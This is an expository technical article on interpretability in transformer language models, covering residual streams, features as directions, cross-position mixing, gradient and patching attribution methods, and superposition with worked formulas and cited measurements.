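# Token-level entanglement in transformer residual streams and its effect on gradient-based attribution

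## Residual streams, features and attribution scores

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence. Each layer updates these vectors, and the network predicts the next token from the final vector in the sequence. Attribution methods try to explain a prediction by scoring how much each token or internal part of the network contributed to it. Many of these methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when one of the vectors changes slightly. By the middle of the network, a single vector holds information from many tokens and about many properties of the text, a mixing loosely called "token-level entanglement". A score for the whole vector therefore doesn't show which of those tokens or properties contributed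 to the prediction.

### The residual stream

A place in the token sequence is a position. A word that occurs twice in a prompt occupies two positions, and each has its own vector. The model begins by looking up a vector for every token in a learned table; this first vector is the embedding. In small models it has hundreds of entries, in large ones sometimes tens of thousands. Each layer then has two parts, an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so after l layers the vector at position t is a plain sum:

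x_t^l = x_t^0 + (attn_t^1 + mlp_t^1) + … + (attn_t^l + mlp_t^l)

Here x_t^0 is the embedding, and attn_t^k and mlp_t^k are the updates that the attention and MLP blocks of layer k added at position t. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They preferred the term to "embedding" partly because some of the vector's space often holds information about tokens at other positions.

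The formula leaves out the normalisation that the model applies to the vector before each attention layer and each MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that for a fixed input this is close to a linear map with a rescaling factor, which is why most analyses keep the simple sum. The sum shows exactly what each part of the model added, but it is weaker as an account of causes, because the update from layer 10 depends on everything that layers 1 to 9 added.

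After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, a raw score that a softmax function turns into a probability. Because the multiplication is linear, each logit is a sum of direct contributions from the embedding, each MLP and each attention head, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

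An attention layer consists of several such units, called heads, which work in parallel. The output of one head at position t is

head_t = A_{t,1} W x_1 + A_{t,2} W x_2 + … + A_{t,t} W x_t

where x_1 to x_t are the incoming vectors at the current and all earlier positions. (Models that generate text have no access to later positions.) The attention weights A_{t,s} are positive and add up to 1. The head computes them by comparing the vector at position t with the vector at each position s, and they determine how much comes from where. The matrix W is the same for all positions and determines which part of each vector the head copies, usually a thin slice of 64 or 128 dimensions.

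An MLP applies one non-linear function to each position's vector separately, with no such sum over positions, and normalisation also works one position at a time. Attention is therefore the only operation that moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues analyse the extreme case of a transformer with no layers, which can at best learn how often each token follows the current one, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

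### Features as directions

If one rotates the residual stream, and rotates every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. There is thus no reason to expect a single entry of the vector to mean anything on its own. Researchers look for directions instead. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and the usual way to model it is as a fixed direction d_i in the residual stream together with a strength a_i that varies with the input. The vector at position t is then

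x_t = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_m d_m + r_t, or in short x_t = Σ a_i d_i + r_t

where the remainder r_t is whatever the listed directions fail to cover. At the last position of the prompt "The capital of France is", for instance, the vector might contain one direction for the country France, another for "the name of a city comes next" and another for the word "is".

The dot product d_i · x_t estimates the strength a_i. If the directions have length 1, the estimate is exact when d_i is orthogonal to all the other active directions and to the remainder, and approximate otherwise.

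Researchers have no settled definition of a feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the word broadly, for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature's activity must both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the model does with it. They regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation. In its favour, simple linear classifiers can recover many concepts from a model's vectors, and adding a direction to a vector can steer the output. But some features interact non-linearly or spread over several subspaces. Even when one direction switches a behaviour such as refusal on and off, the model may also represent that behaviour elsewhere.

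The equation itself is not very informative, because any vector can be written as a sum over any set of directions plus an unrestricted remainder. Showing that a particular set of directions matches the model's own features requires other evidence.

### Two meanings of "token-level entanglement"

"Token-level entanglement" has no fixed definition in the literature, and it can describe two kinds of mixing in the residual stream. The first is mixing across positions, in which attention copies information from other positions into the vector at one position. The second is mixing of features within one position, known as superposition, in which a single vector holds many features at once, often more than it has dimensions.

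Either can occur without the other. In a single-token prompt, attention has no other position to copy from, but the token's vector can still hold many overlapping features. A model with a very wide residual stream could in principle keep all its features at right angles and still move information between positions. Real models usually have both. In the example above, attention carries the feature for France to the last position, where it shares a vector with features of the word "is".

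In research on subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data, "entangled tokens" instead means vocabulary items whose output probabilities rise together.

### Gradients and patching

An attribution method explains a single number, M. This can be the logit of one token, but researchers often use the difference between two logits, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". The subtraction cancels influences that raise both logits equally, such as the grammatical need for a noun.

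For any vector x inside the model, each entry of the gradient g = ∂M/∂x is the rate at which M changes when only the corresponding entry of x changes slightly. The simplest attribution score is the length of g, which measures sensitivity but has no sign. Gradient × activation, called gradient × input at the embedding layer, is the dot product g · x, which weights each entry's sensitivity by its value. For a linear model, M = w · x + c, the gradient is w, so each entry's weight times its value is exactly its contribution to M.

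Networks are not linear, so gradient × input can miss an input's effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

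Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂M/∂x_i at the point b + α(x − b)] dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1, which is the true change. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to M(x) − M(b), a property called completeness. In practice, the method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations. It also needs a baseline that stands for "no input". For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros.

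Attribution scores also depend on the path from baseline to input. For the function min(x_1, x_2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x_1. Another method, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input 1/2. Both sets of scores sum to 1, and the authors concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

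Activation patching dispenses with gradients and changes the model's internal state directly. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a contrasting one, such as "The capital of Italy is". Then, in the clean run, the researcher replaces one internal activation a with its value a′ from the other run, lets the later layers recompute, and records the change in M. With δ = a′ − a, the effect is

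Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Some studies do the reverse and put clean activations into the contrasting run. In either direction, each component needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

Attribution patching replaces these separate runs with a first-order estimate, g · δ, where g is the gradient at the clean activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute the estimates for all components. Gradient × activation is the special case where the replacement value is zero, so δ = −a and the estimate is −g · a, the predicted effect of deleting the activation.

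For the flat function from before, such an estimate either misses the effect or doubles it, depending only on which run supplies the gradient. Patching from 2 to 0 changes the output by −1, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at 2 is 0. Patching from 0 to 2 changes the output by +1, but the estimate is 2 because the gradient at 0 is 1.

Integrated gradients along the line from a to a′, with everything upstream held fixed, would give Δ exactly but would need many passes for each component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation. It averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs and multiplies that average by each component's activation difference. All components can share the same passes, but the result is no longer exact because everything in the network changes together along that path.

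### Token, position or feature

These tools apply to different objects, and the scores for those objects are easy to confuse. In the table, g_s^l is the gradient of M at position s after layer l, and δ is always the difference between the contrasting run and the clean run.

| Question | What the intervention changes | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Which input token mattered? | the token at position s in the prompt | g_s^0 · δ, with δ the difference in embeddings |
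| Which position at layer l mattered? | the whole vector x_s^l | g_s^l · δ, with δ the difference in that vector |
| Which feature at that position mattered? | only the strength of direction d_i in x_s^l | (g_s^l · d_i) × the difference in strength |

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines token attribution as giving one score per input position. Scoring the positions at layer 20 also gives one score each, so both heat maps have the same format, with a coloured cell above each word. The difference is clear at the last layer, where the model computes its prediction from the final position alone, so the gradient at every other position is exactly zero, whatever the words were.

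In the prompt about France, "France" is the only token that differs from the other prompt, so it determines whether the answer is "Paris" or "Rome". In the early layers, patching the vector at that position should switch the answer. Suppose attention in the middle layers copies the country to the position of "is". After that point, patching the position of "France" has little effect, and patching the position of "is" has nearly the full effect. The high score is now at "is", a word that has nothing to do with countries. The score correctly identifies the position that matters in those layers, but it credits the wrong token if it is read as a score for the input words.

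The question about features remains even when the position is right, because the vector at "is" contains much besides the country. Ferrando and colleagues give the matching intervention. If x is the clean vector, x′ the one from the contrasting run and d a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

x − (x · d) d + (x′ · d) d

This removes the clean strength along d, inserts the other one, and leaves every direction at right angles to d untouched.

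### Faithfulness

An attribution score is faithful to the degree that it matches the effect of changing the scored part. For single components, the two can be compared directly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats the patching effect Δ as the reference and defines the error of attribution patching as Δ − g · δ. An early comparison in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak match between attribution patching and measured patching effects (R² = 0.27), with attribution patching overstating the effects about twofold.

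Researchers also test whole sets of components. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give the formula of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test suite for such methods. One keeps the k highest-scoring components at their clean behaviour, patches all the others, and computes

faithfulness(k) = (M_k − M_0) / (M_all − M_0)

where M_k is the resulting output, M_0 the output with everything patched and M_all the output with nothing patched. A value of 1 means that the k components alone restore the full effect. Success on single components does not guarantee success on sets, a point that Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) make in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Components interact, and a complete account of n of them would require a test of all 2^n subsets.

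The reference is imperfect. Replacing an activation with zeros or noise can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, and later components sometimes compensate for an earlier change, which hides the importance of the patched part. Faithfulness is therefore always relative to a particular intervention, and a report of it should name the replacement values. Completeness can't substitute for faithfulness because it fixes only the total of the scores and leaves open how the method divides it. Ferrando and colleagues cite a proof that integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness, can be unreliable for predicting how a model behaves when its inputs change.

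## How a position comes to hold information from other tokens

### Direct and indirect copying

At the embedding layer, the vector at a position depends on its own token and, in some models, on its place in the sequence. The first attention layer changes this. To keep the algebra short, take a model with one attention head per layer and no MLPs or normalisation. After the first layer, the vector at position t is

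x_t^1 = x_t^0 + Σ_s A_{t,s} W x_s^0

The first term is the old vector, which the residual connection passes on, and the second consists of direct copies from the embeddings. The second layer has its own attention weights B_{t,s} and its own matrix V, and it reads vectors that already contain copies:

x_t^2 = x_t^0 + Σ_s A_{t,s} W x_s^0 + Σ_s B_{t,s} V x_s^0 + Σ_s Σ_u B_{t,s} A_{s,u} V W x_u^0

The last term, indirect mixing, carries information from token u to position t through position s, even if t never attends to u. In "The capital of France is", a first-layer head might copy information from "capital" to the position of "France". A second-layer head that copies from "France" to "is" may then also copy some of that information.

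Information can stay at a position for several layers before it moves on, so the number of possible routes grows quickly. In a 32-layer model, over a billion routes connect two tokens ten positions apart, even if all the heads in a layer count as one. Most of these routes carry almost no information. In a full model, MLPs also transform the mixture between hops, and the attention weights depend on the vectors. The vector at a position can then no longer be written as a simple sum over source tokens, so any measure of mixing has to be approximate.

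The residual connection does not guarantee that the original token survives, because a later layer can write the opposite of what is already there. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 70B by measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the vector it is added to. The values were mostly positive in a short early phase, largely negative for the rest of the first half of the network, and positive again in the second half. The negative values suggest that those layers erase content, but this reading is rough because superposition blurs the difference between erasing one feature and writing another.

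### Measurements on BERT

The best-known figures come from BERT, an encoder model in which every position attends to the words on both sides. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked how sensitive a hidden vector is to each input token. For the vector e_j at position j in some layer, the share of input token i is

share_i = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

Across 408 text samples averaging 58 tokens, the median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. Even this final figure was well above the 1.7% that each token would contribute in an equal split among 58. In the last two layers, the position's own token was the largest single contributor at 70% of positions. Nearby words supplied much of the rest, and the share from distant words grew with depth.

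A second test on the same model seems to support the opposite conclusion. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer vectors to input embeddings, then looked for the embedding in the same sentence nearest to the map's output. This identified the right token 93% of the time.

Attention rollout is a simpler estimate that needs only the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights of each layer over its heads to get a matrix A, mix in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results:

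R = (½A^L + ½I) · … · (½A^1 + ½I)

The entry R_{t,s} estimates how much of token s is in the vector at position t, and the matrix product sums over all routes between them. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the prediction. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the final layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout's advantage almost disappeared on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, where the comparison was with input gradients instead. There the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

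Rollout gives the residual connection half the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) checked that assumption in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. With the attention weights held at their actual values, the output of an attention block splits exactly into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself. The mixing ratio is the length of the part from other positions divided by the sum of the two lengths. They computed this ratio for BERT-base in five ways.

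| What the estimate counts | Mean share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Lengths of the vectors that attention copies | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection fixed at one half | 48.6% |
| Lengths of the vectors, with the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8% |

The drop comes mainly from the residual connection, which passes on much longer vectors than attention produces. Values for individual tokens ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. The analysis covers one attention block at a time and omits the MLPs.

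ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) puts this decomposition into rollout's matrix product. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, also changed how to score each part. If y is the block's output and T_s the part from position s, the contribution of s is proportional to

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − T_s‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. A long vector that points away from y therefore counts for nothing, and a few entries with extreme values no longer dominate the score. To check the resulting token scores, they removed the highest-scoring tokens from movie reviews and measured the average fall in the probability of BERT's predicted class. It was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for the better of two versions of integrated gradients and 0.074 for rollout.

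ALTI passes on each token's contribution in proportion to its share of the vector. If "France" makes up a fifth of a vector, ALTI counts it as a fifth of whatever the next head copies from that position. A real head reads only a low-dimensional subspace of the vector, which may contain all of the information about France or none of it. Exact forward decompositions such as DePass therefore track vectors instead of proportions.

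### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing one layer with many. If each of BERT's 12 attention blocks keeps 81.2% of what was at a position, the share that never left it is 0.812^12, or about 8%, after all 12 blocks. Rollout's assumption gives 0.03%. This calculation is crude because it ignores the MLPs and any information that leaves a position and later returns, but it shows how modest mixing in each layer can add up to heavy mixing overall.

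Accumulation across layers can't explain the first layer, where Brunner and colleagues find that a token's own contribution is only 30.6%. That figure depends on how contribution is measured. Brunner and colleagues add the lengths of all tokens' gradients, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors from other positions and then measure the length of the sum. If 57 context tokens each contribute a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another, the first method gives 57 and the second gives √57, or about 7.5. The gradient also includes the effect that changing a word would have on the attention weights, which Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition holds fixed.

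Attention weights alone are the least reliable guide to how much information a position holds from other tokens. They leave out the residual connection, and a large weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is close to zero. Brunner and colleagues also prove that when a sequence is longer than the head's dimension (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights produce exactly the same output.

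A token can supply a tenth of a vector and still be identifiable 93% of the time, because the size of its contribution doesn't determine whether it can be recovered. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, in models that generate text, two different prompts never produce the same vector at the last position, except for a negligible set of parameter values, and that training preserves this property. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) adds that the original tests found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and that an algorithm can rebuild the prompt from the vector. The last position therefore holds enough information to identify every earlier token. But the differences that make a token recoverable may be too small to influence the prediction, so recoverability is of little help in determining which tokens mattered.

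### Measurements on decoder models

Today's language models are decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) adapted ALTI to three decoder families, GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. In their worked example, the vectors at positions 2 and 3 add 10 and 4 to the logit of the next token, "time", and the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second. The corrected contribution of "upon" is therefore 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

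A version that credits each vector entirely to the token at its own position did about as well at finding the words that determine the grammar of the next word. The correction helped most when those words were far from the prediction, as when a long phrase separates a verb from its subject.

In larger decoders, many heads direct most of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went there. The vector these heads copy from the first position tends to be very short, so they add almost nothing. Rollout would still count their weights as a large flow of information from the first token. Rollout also favours early tokens in decoders because more positions can attend to them, as Abnar and Zuidema had already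 warned. Researchers still use the method, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) stresses that its "information flow" describes the rollout matrices, not the actual path of the hidden vectors.

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks keep a model from mixing so much information between positions that their vectors become hard to tell apart. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change affected other positions. The change spread much further when they removed the special start-of-text token that serves as the sink. Removing that token also puts the model in an unfamiliar state, so the size of the effect may be different in normal use.

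*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that mixing is concentrated at particular depths. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, attention is spread widely over the first 20% of the layers. The vector at the first position then grows to thousands of times its earlier length, and attention sinks dominate until about 85% of the way through the model. In the last layers, attention becomes local. Removing the MLP update that creates the huge vector in Llama 3 8B eliminated the sinks. The paper's mixing score is the entropy of the attention weights, so it measures how widely a head spreads its attention but not how much information the head copies.

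Skipping layers gives more direct evidence. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer of Llama 3.1 70B at all positions up to a chosen point and measured how the updates at later positions changed, using ten school-level maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had large effects on later positions, while skipping one in the second half had hardly any effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

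Late attention layers can still copy information. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) identifies two groups of layers in the second half of Qwen3-8B that are both necessary and sufficient for extracting a named entity from the context. The two results are compatible because a late head at the last position can read what the first half of the network wrote at an earlier position, even if the second half did nothing there. Together, they suggest that earlier positions hold most of the information late heads will use by mid-network, while the last position can keep collecting information in later layers.

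Other measurements give weaker evidence of where the information came from. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of the vectors in Llama 3.2-1B at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, over 262,144 sentences. The entropy rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off, later in deeper layers. This is consistent with a limit on how much context a layer can hold, but it does not show which tokens contributed. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, finds in 14 decoders that the vectors of a multiple-choice prompt collapse towards a few shared directions in the middle layers. This similarity is not evidence of copying, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one vector much longer than the others is enough to make a single direction dominate.

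None of these decoder results gives a figure that can be compared with BERT's 10.7%. They also come from models with public weights and may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### Why training produces mixing

A model trained to predict the next token can learn to store information at a position that helps only with later predictions, because training minimises the sum of the errors at all positions, and attention lets the vector at one position affect the predictions at every later one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the training gradient for a given position into three parts. The direct part comes from the position's own next-token prediction and passes through its vector. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions and also passes through that vector. The shared part bypasses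 the vector but still affects what the position computes, because the model uses the same weights at every position.

Researchers tested pre-caching on an artificial task. Each sequence began with random tokens and continued with the tokens that had most often followed the token "A" in the random part. One solution is for the first layer to mark every position right after an "A" and for the second layer to look up the marked positions. These marks do not help predict the next random token. When the researchers blocked all gradients from later predictions, two-layer models failed to learn the task.

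The same paper examines OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, but the model still represents them to some extent. For these squares, the 95% confidence interval for the influence of the pre-cached gradient was 0.55 to 3.05, while the interval for the direct gradient included zero. The shared gradient had a larger influence than either, with an interval of 2.93 to 9.91. So a position may hold information because later positions use it, or because the same weights compute something useful elsewhere.

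Joining word pieces is a more familiar case. Tokenisers split rare words into several tokens, and the model has to combine them before it can use stored information about the word. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which researchers gave models text with each character as a separate token. They translated the hidden vector at each character into its most likely vocabulary items and counted how many of the original word tokens appeared among them. At the best layer, the recovery score was between 51.1% and 96.8%, depending on the model and dataset. A single letter doesn't identify a word, so these vectors must include information from neighbouring positions. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) reports that some attention heads in Llama 2 merge word pieces in ordinary text, and counts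 them among the heads that matter across many kinds of prediction.

The evidence for summaries stored at punctuation is thinner. A full stop has little meaning of its own and comes after the whole sentence, so it is a convenient place to store a summary. Brunner and colleagues took BERT's attention weights and removed the component that has no effect on a head's output. In the remaining weights, full stops and commas generally received more attention than the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Information evidently moves from punctuation to other positions, but this doesn't establish that it includes a summary. Testing that would require changing the stored content, for example by replacing the vector at a comma with one from a different sentence.

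In the Qwen3-8B experiments, cutting the attention from context words to an entity changed the model's later ability to copy the entity. Yet those context words mostly did not store the entity, except where they had a particular semantic relationship with it. An intermediate position can evidently matter to a later one without holding a copy of the information the later one needs.

### Splitting an update into token-local and interaction parts

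The measures so far ask how much of a vector comes from elsewhere. Another approach takes a single layer's update and asks how much of it one could predict from the position's own vector. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, writes the vector after a layer as

x_t^{l+1} = T(x_t^l) + r_t

where T uses only the vector at position t and r_t is the remainder. To find T for a given vector, Yoo collects its nearest neighbours among the model's vectors and fits a simple map, such as a low-rank matrix, from their values before the layer to their values after it.

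On Wikipedia text, the token-local part pointed in almost the same direction as the full update, while the remainder was often more than 60 degrees away from it. Yoo then replaced a layer's output with T alone and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions tended to change more when the approximation error was larger, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models, though only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. The remainder can therefore matter a good deal for the output even though it contributes little to the update's direction.

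The remainder r_t includes token-local computation that is too complex for the simple map, as well as mixing across positions, and Yoo does not equate it with mixing alone. Where the linear approximation was worst, the correlation between its error and the change in predictions was only 0.06, compared with 0.53 when a small MLP replaced it. T can also absorb some interaction between positions, since neighbouring vectors may come from similar contexts and receive similar information from attention. The vector that goes into T already contains whatever earlier layers copied there, so "token-local" describes the latest update, not the origin of the information.

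A related study, *On the Geometric Structure of Token–Token Interactions in Deep Language Models* (ICML 2026), keeps the target word and sentence structure fixed while replacing other words with words from chosen semantic categories, so any systematic change in the target's vector must come from the context. It splits each update to that vector into a token-local part and a remainder, much as Yoo does, and tests which part varies with the category. The experiment covers Pythia and LLaMA transformers and Mamba, which passes information along the sequence without attention, in sizes from 160 million to 70 billion parameters.

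The variation between categories was more concentrated in the remainder than in the full update, and this pattern was statistically significant in permutation tests. The researchers also tried to steer the output by adding category-specific directions to the model's vectors. Where the experiment isolated the interaction cleanly, directions from the remainder shifted the output towards the intended category, and larger doses shifted it more. Directions that still included the token-local part were less precise and sometimes pushed the output the wrong way.

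## How one vector holds many features

A vector can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This can make the features hard to separate even when the vector contains no information from other positions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word embeddings from 2016 and 2018. Most of what researchers know about superposition comes from small networks built to display it.

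### More directions than dimensions

A space with n dimensions can contain at most n directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents m features as directions and m is larger than n, some of the directions must overlap. For directions of length 1, the overlap is the dot product d_i · d_j, which is 0 at a right angle, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

In a real model, the clearest place to count directions is the output. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that the residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, while the unembedding matrix computes a logit from it for each of more than 128,000 tokens, or about 31 output directions per dimension. The image classifier ResNet-18 likewise computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. With more directions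 than dimensions, some output directions must overlap, but we can't conclude from this that the middle layers hold 128,000 separate features.

The overlaps can be very small, however. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a classical lower bound for the largest overlap among m directions of length 1:

largest |d_i · d_j| ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

Among 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap (absolute cosine similarity) of about 0.015 or more. Random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 1/64 here, or roughly the same value, though some pairs overlap much more. If a fixed small overlap is allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

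### The interference formula

The cost of overlap appears when a later part of the model reads one feature. Take the vector x = Σ a_i d_i + r, with all directions of length 1, and form its dot product with d_j. The term for feature j itself is a_j (d_j · d_j) = a_j, so

d_j · x = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (d_i · d_j) + d_j · r

If the listed directions account for the whole vector, the last term is zero. The sum in the middle is the interference. Suppose the feature for France has strength 2 and its direction overlaps by 0.1 with a direction for chess. The reading for chess is then 0.2, although the prompt has nothing to do with chess.

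Sparsity limits interference because only active features contribute to the sum. Suppose 20 other features are active with strength 1, and their overlaps with d_j are random and typically 1/64 in size. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the interference is typically √20/64, or about 0.07, which is small next to a signal of 1. If all 128,000 features were active at once, the interference would be about 5.6, much larger than the signal.

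In the worst case, none of the 20 overlaps cancel, and they add up to 20/64, or 0.31. To keep the worst-case interference k/√n within a tolerance ε, where k is the number of active features, the model needs n ≥ k²/ε² dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that this quadratic growth is nearly unavoidable when features are read linearly. To store m features, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

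Methods from compressed sensing need only about k log(m/k) dimensions to recover the same strengths exactly. But they solve an optimisation problem for every input, which a single network layer can't do. Garg and colleagues also show, for features that are simply on or off, that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear reading doesn't greatly raise the limit. These results guarantee a correct reading for every combination of k features, so the average over ordinary text could be better.

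The formula assumes that the model reads each feature along the same direction that stores it, but a layer can read feature j with a different vector b_j. The interference then depends on b_j · d_i. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with overlapping "cat" and "happy" directions. If the vector that reads "cat" is orthogonal to the direction that stores "happy", and vice versa, both readings are exact. With more features than dimensions, no choice of reading vectors can eliminate interference for all features at once.

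### What a bias and a ReLU can filter out

A neuron in an MLP can do more than take a dot product. It can add a bias b and apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero:

reading_j = ReLU(d_j · x + b)

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The first feature points up and the second points down, so x = a_1 − a_2, where a_1 and a_2 are the features' strengths. ReLU(x) recovers the first strength and ReLU(−x) recovers the second. If each strength is 0 or 1, both readings are exact unless both features are active, in which case x = 0 and both seem absent. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, this happens with probability p². The ReLU readings explain a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear reading explains 50%, however rare the features are.

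Three features fit into two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, where each pair has an overlap of −1/2. When only one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. But when all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from an input with no active features.

Removing positive interference requires a negative bias. With an overlap of 0.1 and strengths of 1, a bias of −0.1 removes the false reading, but it also lowers a true reading from 1 to 0.9 and hides any true signal weaker than 0.1. If two such features are active together, the interference is 0.2 and half of it gets through. The filter also can't correct the reading of an active feature. For example, a signal of 1 with interference of −0.3 comes out as 0.6 after the bias.

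This filtering happens where a neuron reads the residual stream. The stream itself has no ReLU, so the overlapping features remain in it for every later layer.

### Training small networks to share dimensions

None of this shows that training would produce such an arrangement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this on artificial data with known features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list of m strengths, a, into an n-dimensional vector x and tries to rebuild the list:

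x = W a,  a′ = ReLU(Wᵀ x + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, which training can rotate, lengthen or shrink to zero. The error is Σ I_i (a_i − a′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network always kept as many of the most important features as it had dimensions, stored them at right angles, and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, the result depended on sparsity. Given five features and two dimensions, the network trained on dense data again kept only the top two. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

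The change comes from a tradeoff in which storing a feature lowers the error on that feature but raises the error on others through interference. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all negative interference, so a negative overlap adds no error. As features become rarer, inputs with only one active feature make up a larger share of the inputs with any active features.

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

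D_j = ‖d_j‖² / Σ_i (d̂_j · d_i)²

where d̂_j is d_j scaled to length 1 and the sum includes j itself. The values clustered at a few fractions, each of which matches a regular shape.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
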